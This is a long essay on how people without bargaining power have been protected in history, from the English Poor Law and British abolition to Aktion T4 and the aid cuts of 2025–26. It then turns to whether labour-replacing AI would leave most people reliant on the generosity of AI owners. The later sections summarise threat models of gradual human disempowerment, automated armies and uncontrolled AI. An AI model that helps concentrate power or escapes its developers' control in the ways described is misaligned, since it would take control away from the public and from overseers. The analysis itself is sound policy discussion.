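Relief under England's Poor Law probably saved many lives. The economic historians Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda found that bad harvests had once caused many deaths in England, but that this effect weakened greatly during the seventeenth century. In the 1690s hunger and disease killed more than a million people in France and perhaps a tenth of the population of Scotland, while England had no comparable disaster. Scottish parishes had a similar duty to the poor but relied mostly on church collections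 instead of a compulsory tax like England's. England also had better farmland and cheaper transport, so the Poor Law does not explain the whole difference.

### The rich as a reserve for emergencies

The bargain that Klaas takes from the historian Guido Alfani, in which the rich served as a reserve for emergencies, replaced an older hostility to wealth. Medieval theologians had regarded a merchant who piled up money as a sinner, but by the early fifteenth century northern Italian cities had too many rich merchants to dismiss them all in this way. Alfani, in *High Society's Changing Role Through the Ages*, finds the new argument in a work that the Florentine writer Poggio Bracciolini completed in 1428. It argues that a city should keep greedy people as a "private barn of money", just as it keeps public granaries. (The work is a dialogue, and Bracciolini gave this argument to a character who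 is defending greed.)

The rich did pay in emergencies, though they often had no choice. Governments imposed special taxes and forced loans during wars, famines and plagues. Alfani gives a late example in *The wealthy were once seen as sinners. Now they're admired as heroes* (New Humanist, 2024). In 1917 Andrew Bonar Law, Britain's finance minister, threatened to confiscate the assets of banks and insurance companies if financiers did not lend enough for the war.

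A rich man could also gain power by paying to help his city. Florence exiled the banker Cosimo de' Medici in 1433 because his enemies accused him of plotting against the republic. The city then lost a war and came close to financial collapse, so it called him back the next year. Cosimo rescued it with his own money and then ruled it in all but name.

It is hard to tell how much of this money reached people without leverage. Much of it paid for wars, and lenders usually expected repayment with interest. The duty also did not stop wealth from becoming more concentrated. Nic Johnson notes in *The Embarrassment of Riches*, a review of Alfani's book, that the richest tenth of Italians owned a little under half of all wealth in 1450 and 80 per cent by 1800.

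Alfani argues that the rich have been much less willing to contribute in the crises since 2008 and have mostly opposed higher taxes on themselves. If he is right, the duty weakened once governments stopped enforcing it. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the modern rich, who pay income tax every year, whereas a fifteenth-century merchant paid much less between emergencies.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

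A captive on a Spanish slave ship in 1840 had nothing to offer British voters and no way to threaten them. Yet from 1807 to 1867 Britain tried to stop other countries' slave ships as well as its own. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* describes this as the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern international history. It estimates that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year.

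Ships, diplomats and courts accounted for only 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the estimated cost is business Britain gave up, including 0.55 per cent from the slave trade itself and 0.54 per cent from exports to the British West Indies. The items add up to 1.95 per cent, slightly more than the total Kaufmann and Pape give. Merchants must have found other uses for some of their ships and capital, so the true loss could be much smaller.

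Abolition required a real sacrifice from people in Britain, and they knew it. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield signed a petition against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. When Parliament agreed to compensate slave owners in 1833, it expected to raise taxes by 4 per cent for ten years to pay them.

Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, but almost nobody acted on this belief until the 1780s. The organisers of the abolition campaign were mainly Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They feared that God would punish the whole country for slavery. They also connected slavery with their own grievances, because the bishops and aristocrats who restricted Dissenters' rights often supported the planters. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for Africans alone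 would not have moved the Dissenters to accept such large sacrifices, though their motives made little difference to the people rescued from slave ships.

The Dissenters' influence over Parliament mattered much more. Few of them could vote before 1832, but in 1792 abolitionists collected about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of men in the country. The aristocrats who abolished the slave trade in 1807 wanted to look responsive to the public, and abolition reduced their power less than electoral reform would have. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. The two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in a general election between 1835 and 1857, so neither could safely offend them. In 1841 the government proposed lower duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own MPs deserted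 it, and the government fell.

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols. They found that MPs supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

Britain's commitment to ending the slave trade had limits. In 1846 Parliament removed the extra duties on foreign sugar, which made sugar cheaper for consumers. Demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. The navy's patrols freed about 150,000 captives over the whole campaign, but British officials made many of them serve apprenticeships or join the army, and sent tens of thousands to the West Indies as indentured labourers.

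Enslaved people in Britain's own colonies had more leverage, because they produced the sugar and could revolt. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had rebelled in 1791 and later won independence. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of people in Jamaica stopped work, and some burned estates. Soldiers, militias and courts killed more than 500 of them. Planters burned the chapels of missionaries they blamed for the revolt, which outraged British Dissenters. In 1832 Thomas Buxton, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, warned of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery there.

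Historians disagree over whether the rebels or the voters contributed more to emancipation. Earlier revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 had not brought it about, which suggests that rebellion alone was not enough. By 1833 the rebels had allies who had just helped to elect a new Parliament, and between 140 and 200 of its members had promised to vote for emancipation. Without those allies, the government might have responded to the Jamaican revolt mainly by sending more troops.

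### Care for people who cannot work or fight

Very old people and people with severe disabilities have even less to withhold than slaves did, yet modern states spend heavily on them. In 2021 rich countries spent an average of nearly 2 per cent of national income on long-term care, and most of the people who received it would never work again.

Children are a less useful test of whether elites' duties protect people without bargaining power, because elites may help them for the sake of what they can do as adults. Britain began to provide school meals in 1906, a few years after the army had rejected large numbers of Boer War volunteers as unfit. Politicians who felt no pity for hungry children could still have supported the meals to get healthier recruits.

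In the 1870s, local officials in Britain cut the number of people receiving relief outside the workhouse by about a third, and the cuts affected old people too. In 1908, after most working-class men had won the vote and trade unions had campaigned on the issue, Parliament introduced a pension of up to five shillings a week for poor people over 70. Most of the first pensioners were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections, but their sons could, and many had been supporting their mothers out of their wages.

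Governments generally extended support to disabled soldiers before other disabled people. The English Parliament ordered parishes to help maimed soldiers in 1593, when it needed men to fight Spain. After the First World War, governments paid pensions to millions of disabled veterans. Workers usually came next. The United States created disability insurance in 1956, but only for people who had worked and paid contributions for long enough. Disabled Americans who had never been able to work had no national system of payments until 1974.

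Governments helped these groups in roughly the order that leverage would predict. Public ideas about who had earned support would predict much the same order, and probably had some influence too. People who had never worked were still waiting when others already had pensions, but they did eventually get support.

People with little leverage often got help because their relatives insisted on it. Until the early 1970s, Pennsylvania's schools could turn away children whom psychologists judged unable to benefit from education. An association of parents sued the state in 1971, and the state agreed to teach these children. Parents elsewhere brought similar cases. Congress found that public schools excluded about a million disabled children altogether, and in 1975 it required the schools to educate every disabled child.

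New York State paid to house more than 5,000 people with intellectual disabilities at the Willowbrook State School, so it had accepted some duty towards them, but it neglected them when outsiders were not watching. In 1972 a television reporter, Geraldo Rivera, filmed residents lying naked in their own filth. Parents sued, and in 1975 the state agreed to improve conditions and move most of the residents into smaller homes.

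Some disabled people also gained leverage by organising. In 1977 more than a hundred protesters, many of them in wheelchairs, occupied a federal office in San Francisco for nearly four weeks. They wanted the government to sign anti-discrimination rules it had delayed for years. The Black Panthers brought them hot meals, and a machinists' union helped some of them travel to Washington. The government signed the rules. Many of Willowbrook's residents could not have organised such a protest.

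A state can spend generously on people and still mistreat them. Between 1935 and 1975 Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people, many under pressure from officials who thought them unfit to be parents. Supporters of the policy argued, among other things, that it would reduce welfare spending.

### The killing of disabled patients in Germany

Nazi propaganda portrayed people in asylums as a burden Germans could not afford. One poster put the lifetime cost of a man with a hereditary illness at 60,000 Reichsmarks, with a reminder to readers that this was their money too. Pupils using one school textbook had to calculate how many homes the state could build for the price of an asylum.

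In the autumn of 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. Staff of the programme, which became known as Aktion T4, used questionnaires to ask asylums what work each patient did and whether anyone visited regularly. Historians who examined about 3,000 of the victims' medical files found that the ability to do useful work strongly influenced who lived, although doctors killed Jewish patients whether they could work or not. By August 1941 the staff had gassed more than 70,000 people. One of the programme's statisticians calculated that these deaths would save Germany about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years.

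Relatives soon became suspicious. Some received an urn of ashes and a letter giving an impossible cause of death, such as appendicitis in a man who had no appendix. A few judges and clergymen protested privately. On 3 August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from the pulpit. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, nobody would be safe once they were injured at work, wounded in war or old. The warning gave his listeners a selfish reason to care about the patients, and it was especially persuasive because Germany had just invaded the Soviet Union and almost every family had a man in the army.

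Some Nazi officials wanted to hang Galen. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that if they did, the regime would lose the support of Catholics in the region for the rest of the war. On 24 August Hitler ordered the gassing of patients to stop.

Public protest was probably one reason for the order, but historians disagree about how important it was. The organisers had already killed about as many people as they had originally planned, and many of the staff soon went on to run death camps in occupied Poland. The killing of disabled children never stopped. Doctors and nurses continued to kill adults, more quietly, by starvation and overdose. By the end of the war they had killed about 200,000 patients in Germany and Austria.

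Patients had some protection because they had relatives, and those relatives were backed by a Church that the regime did not want to fight during a war. German Jews had few such allies. When the regime began deporting them in large numbers in October 1941, no bishop denounced the deportations the way Galen had denounced the killing of patients.

### Foreign aid and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

People who receive foreign aid cannot vote in the country that pays for it. Governments have nevertheless given aid for more than sixty years, and the total usually grew even during economic crises. According to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), it rose by 38 per cent across the oil shocks of the 1970s and by 20 per cent during the debt crises of the 1980s. ("ODA" stands for official development assistance, the standard measure of aid.)

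Some foreign aid served the donor governments' own interests. Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found in 2000 that a poor country's colonial past and its votes at the United Nations strongly influenced how much aid it received. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a country received 59 per cent more American aid when it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, where its vote mattered more. Until now, aid had fallen for three years in a row only once, between 1992 and 1995, when donors no longer needed allies against the Soviet Union.

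The American programme against AIDS, PEPFAR, is harder to explain this way. President George W. Bush launched it in 2003 with strong support from evangelical Christians, and it spent most of its money in African countries that had little power over the United States. Researchers credit the programme with saving more than 26 million lives, according to *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*.

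Aid has cost donors little, however. Kaufmann and Pape calculate that aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23 per cent of donors' national income between 1975 and 1996, about an eighth of their estimate for the campaign against the slave trade. Rich countries spend far more than this on long-term care for their own residents, whose relatives can vote.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump froze American aid, and his administration then dismantled USAID, the agency that delivered most of it. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), total aid fell by 23.1 per cent after inflation, the largest annual drop on record. That left $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of the donors' national income. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also gave less.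 In June 2026 the OECD projected a further fall of 6.9 per cent in 2026.

Donors could still afford to give. Their economies grew in 2025, and the OECD calculates that aid would have risen by 1.4 per cent in 2026 if they had kept giving the same share of their income.

Donors also remained willing to help a country they had strong reasons to care about. Counting money from European Union institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, mostly from Europe and partly in loans, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Ukrainians were in great need, but they were also fighting an army that many European governments feared.

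Researchers expect cuts to foreign aid to kill millions of people. In *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (2025), Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues linked USAID's work to about 92 million fewer deaths between 2001 and 2021. They projected 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 8.5 to 19.7 million) if the steep American cuts continued. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), which covers all donors, projects 9.4 million additional deaths if aid keeps declining as it has, or 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. In *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* (2026), Barreix Sibils, Anderle and colleagues project more than 7.9 million in 59 poorer countries.

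Some of the same researchers produced these figures using similar methods, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the studies were independent. The researchers followed countries over time and compared death rates when aid per person was high and when it was low. In Barreix Sibils and colleagues' data, death rates were 24 per cent lower when a country received more than about $52 a person each year than when it received less than about $12. The researchers allowed for income, war, schooling and other differences, but donors may give more to governments that are already reducing death rates.

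Models of particular diseases provide a partial check. According to *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning*, a complete and unreplaced end to American funding would cause 4.1 million additional deaths from AIDS by 2030 (range 1.6 to 6.6 million). The United States has not ended all its funding. Some effects are too uncertain to model. In *The Delivery Disconnect*, Bilinski, Ciaranello and colleagues (2026) explain why they could not estimate how the cuts would affect the number of babies who catch HIV from their mothers. The true toll could therefore be well above or below these projections, but even the low end of most of them is in the millions.

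### What allies with leverage can do

People without leverage seem to have kept receiving help longest when others with leverage, such as voters, churches, courts or relatives, insisted on it. This pressure may have mattered less than it appears, because allies prefer causes they can win and elites might have helped anyway.

No voter or court made the Qing emperor feed the people of Zhili, and the granary system still lasted for more than a century. But he needed peasants to pay taxes and stay peaceful, so the granaries are better evidence of self-interested sharing than of what duty can do alone.

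The American aid cuts allow a better comparison, because patients who needed HIV drugs and women who needed contraception had equally little power over Congress. In 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel about $9 billion it had already approved, mostly for foreign aid. Several Republican senators objected to a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, and the Senate removed that cut before passing the rest. Family planning had less support in the governing party and some determined opponents. According to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2025*, the administration cancelled almost all the money Congress had approved for family planning, and donor governments' total spending on it fell by 43 per cent.

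PEPFAR's allies could not fully protect it either. The January freeze stopped much of its work before Congress could respond, and some clinics closed. Patients who miss months of HIV treatment cannot make up for it when funding resumes.

Courts gave recipients of American aid less protection than they had given disabled children in Pennsylvania. The children's parents could argue that the Constitution entitled their children to an education. People in other countries have no such right to American aid, so aid organisations sued, arguing that the president had to spend what Congress had approved. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion while the case continued, because it thought the organisations probably had no right to sue under the relevant law. Congress approved the usual amount for family planning again in 2026, but the administration has left family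 planning out of its new health agreements with recipient countries.

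## The argument over what happens if AI replaces workers and soldiers

Most of the allies who protected people without leverage had leverage themselves because somebody needed them. The parents who sued Pennsylvania worked and voted, British Dissenters could swing a close election, and German Catholics had sons in the army. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that can do nearly all paid and military work more cheaply than people, could leave the allies without leverage, like the people they help. No past case matches this closely, so both sides of the debate reason mainly from incentives and use history as a rough guide.

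### The pessimistic argument

Pessimists start from the claim that governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. Technology companies, for example, have given programmers free meals and done their laundry because rivals wanted to hire them too. *The Intelligence Curse*, which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in 2025, argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt.

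*Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies this to whole societies. People influence institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because human work keeps them functioning. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because no society has ever existed without it.

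The next premise is that AI could end this dependence. *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes earlier machines as multipliers of human work. A machine might let one worker produce a thousand times more, but it produced nothing on its own, so factory owners always needed somebody to run it. AI that could do everything a worker does would remove that need. In the essay's example, 10,000 people own all the AI and robots. They could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A strike would be useless because the owners would not need the strikers' work.

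If AI replaced human workers, almost all income would go to the owners of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why this would increase inequality. The ability to work is spread fairly evenly, since each person has only one brain, but a small share of people own most capital, and an even smaller share own AI. Mass unemployment is not certain even if AI does every job better, because some people might keep working for very low pay.

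In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers could therefore be unusually well paid, and see little reason to demand guarantees, shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a dictator with an automated army would not face this risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that he could build a force of drones and robots that obeyed every order and crushed any uprising. Drago and Laine give an ancient example of weapons changing who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it. Iron later armed whole armies of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. Robots could concentrate it again, and AI surveillance could find the organisers of a revolt before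 it began. Elites would then no longer face the threat of revolt that forces them to share in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes could replace these other kinds of leverage. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but it would no longer depend on its citizens for money, and they would depend on it. A hostile government could threaten to stop the payments. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where tax revenue comes from. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country. A much higher figure, coming mostly from AI companies, would be a sign that governments needed workers less.

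If all these premises hold, most people would have to rely on kindness. The title of *The benevolence of the butcher* alludes to Adam Smith's remark that people get their dinner from the butcher because selling meat is in his own interest. The essay predicts that some owners of AI would be generous anyway, just as some companies treat their workers better than they have to, but that such owners would be exceptions.

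Drago and Laine go further and write that powerful organisations do not care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". This is too strong, because Britain's campaign against the slave trade and America's HIV programme helped people who had almost nothing to offer in return. But both cost only a small share of national income. Even if the pessimists are wrong about human motives, they could still be right that duty alone would support people much less generously than the present mixture of duty, need and fear.

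### How much work AI has replaced so far

AI has improved quickly at office work, though most manual jobs still need people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench, a software engineering test, in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. By 2025 the best systems could match or outperform up to 47 per cent of professionals on a set of tasks from their own industries. The systems available in late 2026 are considerably more capable and can complete long programming tasks with little supervision.

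The effects on employment have fallen mainly on people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track employment using payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) describes their August 2026 update. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10 per cent in the rest, a relative gap of about 19 per cent, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, and it was largest where AI did tasks instead of helping workers to do them. Among workers of all ages, exposure to AI made little or no difference to employment.

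Other countries show a similar pattern. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* (2026) reports that South Korea had 285,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, and that 94 per cent of the loss was in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. South Korea's shrinking youth population explains part of the loss, but not why it was concentrated in those industries. The investment bank Goldman Sachs found that employment in American call centres was 39 per cent below its earlier trend, although it cautioned that AI might not be the only cause.

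American employers as a whole still need workers. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). However, 178,000 people left the workforce, employers cut 6,000 jobs, and hourly wages rose by only 3 per cent over the year. Still, Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026) reports nearly 7.4 million job openings, the most in more than two years, and the fewest layoffs since mid-2024. Investment in AI has also created work for builders and factory workers.

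Most adults in rich countries therefore still have the leverage that comes from work. Young people who cannot get a first job have less, because they cannot strike. These figures suggest that people still have time to use their leverage before they lose it, but the figures cannot refute the pessimists, whose argument is about AI that can do nearly everything.

### Alexander's arithmetic

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks that even a weak sense of duty could protect people if AI made the world rich enough. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he mocked the fear among well-off people in Silicon Valley that anyone who fails to get rich soon will join a "permanent underclass". He thought a few oligarchs were unlikely to end up owning everything. Even if they did, he wrote, an owner who had promised to give away a tenth of his wealth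 might own whole galaxies, and if he kept his promise, ordinary people could each expect a moon.

Alexander set out the sums in *Open Thread 415* (2026). Suppose that the economy becomes G times as large and that everyone except the owners of AI loses their income. The share of the new economy that would keep everyone else as well off as now is at most

s = 1 ÷ G.

If the economy grows 100-fold, which Alexander compares to the Industrial Revolution, 1 per cent of it would equal today's entire output. If it grows a million-fold as people settle the solar system, 0.0001 per cent would equal today's output. Anyone with $25,000 in shares would have $2.5 million after 100-fold growth if the shares kept pace with the economy. Alexander points out that Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. He therefore expects the owners of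 AI to share the much smaller percentage needed to match today's output.

By the same formula, the transition could be dangerous. If the economy had only doubled by the time most people lost their wages, keeping them as well off as before could take up to half of everything it produced. Alexander accepts that people in the industries that lose jobs first may be a very large group, and that they may have "a very bad time" and may run out of savings before the growth arrives.

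He still regards gradual disempowerment, coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy as serious dangers, but more to democracy and freedom than to anyone's standard of living. Pettit would put it more strongly, since a person who owns a moon only as long as an oligarch allows it is still dominated.

### What the owners would have to give, and to whom

The 25 per cent that American governments redistribute is poor evidence of what owners would give out of duty. Much of it pays for pensions and health care, which voters demand for themselves and their relatives. If votes stopped mattering, the 2 per cent that goes to charity would be a better guide. That figure includes gifts to churches and universities, not only help for people in need, and many of the donors are far from rich. It is still twice what Alexander's 100-fold case requires, so the objection weakens his argument but does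 not defeat it.

People in countries that do not own AI would be in a worse position, because they cannot vote for the governments that tax its owners. The closest present comparison is foreign aid. If donors became 100 times richer and gave the same share of their income as in 2025, aid would be about $17 trillion a year at today's prices, or roughly $2,500 for each of the seven billion or so people who live elsewhere. That is more than the average income in the poorest countries but much less than the average in Mexico or Thailand, where people would be far poorer than now if they lost all their other income to AI.

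*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares the United States, which hosts the owners of AI, with Britain and the European Union, which would pay them to use it. It finds that the two groups need almost opposite policies. It also finds that, whoever owns the AI, a government that promised a basic income without high enough taxes would fall into debt that grew faster than its economy.

Prices could also change the sum. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities became unaffordable while entertainment was almost free. Alexander himself predicted in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) that land on Earth would "balloon in value". To see the effect, suppose that people now spend a fraction h of their income on scarce goods such as land, and that these goods become p times as expensive while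 other prices stay the same. Buying everyone what they have now then takes a share of the economy equal to

s = (1 − h + hp) ÷ G.

If people spend a fifth of their income on scarce goods such as land, and the price of those goods rises 100-fold along with the economy, the share of income that would have to be redistributed is about 21 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Even if the economy and the price of land both grew a million-fold, the share would still be 20 per cent. Democratic governments already redistribute more than that, but charitable giving is far below it in every country.

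This example is deliberately harsh. Homeowners would gain if land prices rose, and the supply of energy can grow. People might also accept less land in exchange for other things, or move to settlements in space or to the virtual worlds that Alexander imagines. But the example still shows that Alexander's tiny percentages depend on owners leaving enough land and energy for everyone else, as well as on their generosity with money.

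Owners may also use their power to do harm. One of Alexander's critics argued in 2026 that powerful people have an urge to dominate others as well as an urge to give, and that extreme inequality would bring out more of the urge to dominate. Some people would live under kind owners and others under cruel ones. The arithmetic counts what owners give but not what they might forbid or take away. The dictator games that allowed taking as well as giving are one reason for concern.

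The critic's opponent replied that states already support welfare recipients and prisoners, whom they do not need as workers or soldiers. This is a good answer to the claim that the powerful discard everybody who is no longer useful. Some of this support goes against what voters want. British MPs stopped the hanging of murderers in 1965, although polls showed that most of the public wanted to keep the death penalty.

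However, these groups are less isolated than the reply implies. Most welfare recipients can vote, and many workers support benefits because they may need them one day. Prisoners have lawyers, and their human guards can talk to reporters. Allies with leverage insist on much of the help these groups receive, as they do with care for disabled people. Welfare recipients and prisoners are also a minority whom the rest of society can afford to support. Their treatment is weak evidence of what would happen if nine-tenths of the population needed support and nobody outside the elite could insist on it.

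### Whether generous owners would lose ground

Competition could reduce the influence of generous owners even if they never changed their minds. Suppose that two people start with equal fortunes, each of which earns 5 per cent a year. One reinvests everything. The other gives away about a fifth of her return, so her fortune grows at 4 per cent. After 100 years her share of their combined wealth is

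1.04¹⁰⁰ ÷ (1.04¹⁰⁰ + 1.05¹⁰⁰) = 50.5 ÷ (50.5 + 131.5),

or about 28 per cent. After 200 years it is about 13 per cent.

After a century, the fortune of the owner who gives is 50 times its original size, and so is her yearly gift. Neither she nor the people she helps are poor. The danger is that the other owner is now far richer and can outbid her for land or for influence over the government. He could also use his money to stop her from giving, if he wants to.

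The loss also depends heavily on how much she gives. If she gave away 1 per cent of her return instead of a fifth, her fortune would grow at 4.95 per cent a year, and she would still hold about 49 per cent of the total after a century. Competition is therefore a weak objection if Alexander is right that very small gifts would be enough, but a serious one if expensive land or slow growth means owners have to give much more.

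A tax on both fortunes would remove the giver's disadvantage, but countries also compete. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that did not. They add that abundance would not end this rivalry, since greed and competition between states have no natural limit. Companies and wealthy people can also move their money abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* allows for this in its treatment of wealth taxes. Governments could agree on a common minimum tax, but each would be tempted to undercut the others.

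Inheritance makes the outcome harder to predict. A founder who believes in sharing cannot be sure that his grandchildren will, and they may ask why they should support millions of people who do nothing for them. In his 2025 essay, Alexander notes that inheritance also breaks up fortunes, since an owner with four children who each have four leaves every grandchild a sixteenth. With more owners, it is more likely that at least one is generous. But returns from AI might be so high that each sixteenth soon outgrew the original fortune, and medicine might let owners live indefinitely. A generous owner could then keep sharing without relying on his heirs, but people who depended on a cruel owner could not hope to outlive him.

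### Whether people would lose power to AI or to other people

Kulveit and colleagues think even the elite could lose control as companies and governments handed more and more decisions to AI to keep up with rivals. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He points out that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, so they would receive the income from AI. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent. He also thinks the few dozen people who lead the main AI companies and governments could cooperate to avoid losing power, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them.

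His criticism assumes that developers learn to make AI do what its owners want. Given that, he guesses that a future in which every human loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI that developers failed to control. But he agrees with the pessimists that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they did not need.

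For people without capital, this disagreement is mostly about who would rule them. If Davidson is right, they would depend on a small human elite, whose sense of duty could decide how they lived. That sense of duty might not help them for long if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because the elite would lose the power to act on it.

By relying on capital income, Davidson also assumes that owners' property stays safe. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but a person who lives entirely on investments cannot recover if the government confiscates them or fails to prevent their theft. Small investors would therefore need the state's protection more than ever, at a time when they had the least influence over it.

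More encouragingly, Davidson argues that because gradual disempowerment would happen slowly, people could see it coming and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and others for leaving out conflict. Workers who lose their jobs are likely to organise against the change, and others may organise to defend it, perhaps including a bloc of people loyal to AI. History supports the expectation of resistance, since Highland crofters and English farm labourers both fought back, but it gives less reason to assume that resistance succeeds in time or benefits the people who resist.

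### Whether existing democracies would last

Alexander's 2025 essay gives a more political reason for optimism: voters could tax the owners. People who now oppose wealth taxes because they want to encourage investment might accept them for immortal billionaires who no longer worked. He also expects governments to have many chances to require AI systems to obey the state over the company that built them. If several companies and countries had powerful AI, perhaps no single group would be strong enough to overthrow an elected government. He considers this outcome "pretty likely".

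*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal responsibility of AI systems, likewise argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and could use that power to share the gains with those who lose their jobs. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions resist change. They cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. An elite that already has everything it wants may also see little reason to risk a coup.

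The oil comparison is limited because even Norway still depends on its people's work and taxes. Elections could also survive without giving voters much control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is, so people's votes affect few decisions. Some defenders of this view compare voters with the British monarch, who no longer runs the government that acts in his name. But Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and an invasion drove out James II, so the example is better evidence that rulers lose power to people who can use force against them, which is what worries the pessimists about robot armies.

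AI could also make it cheaper to influence how people vote. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs public support and can pay to change what the public wants. A single elite gains by dividing the public as deeply as possible, and cheaper persuasion lets it do so faster. The results are less simple when two elites compete. The paper is theoretical and does not measure AI's effect on voters. If the model is right, owners could let elections continue and still avoid being taxed.

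Some researchers therefore want people to act while they still have leverage. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. It overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when both states provide extensive public services. The proposal also faces the commitment problem, because a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money.

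*The benevolence of the butcher* proposes giving people new leverage instead. Everyone would hold part of a cryptographic key, and the most powerful AI systems would obey an order only if enough people contributed their parts. The systems' owners would then need the public's consent even if they no longer needed its work. The essay acknowledges that it has no practical design for this. No single person should be able to paralyse a country by refusing, but a few million people acting together should be able to stop a dangerous order. The scheme would also protect only people in countries that adopted it, and only if nobody could build an equally powerful system without the key requirement.

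## What the owners of AI companies have pledged and what would hold them to it

Some owners of AI companies have promised to share their gains. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Elon Musk replied by recommending giving shares directly to the public, and the next day he promised a share in his company SpaceX to every child in America.

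SpaceX and Anthropic both had reasons to want the public's goodwill. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* cites a June survey in which 71 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The two companies also compete with each other, and Musk doubled his offer five weeks later. Such rivalry can make owners more generous as long as they care what the public thinks of them.

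### Anthropic's fund

The fund would be a limited liability company owned by Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, it could give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, but it could not give money to political campaigns or lobbyists. Anthropic named AI's effect on workers as one issue the fund might address. Anthropic has not limited the fund to Americans, but it has made no promises to people in other countries.

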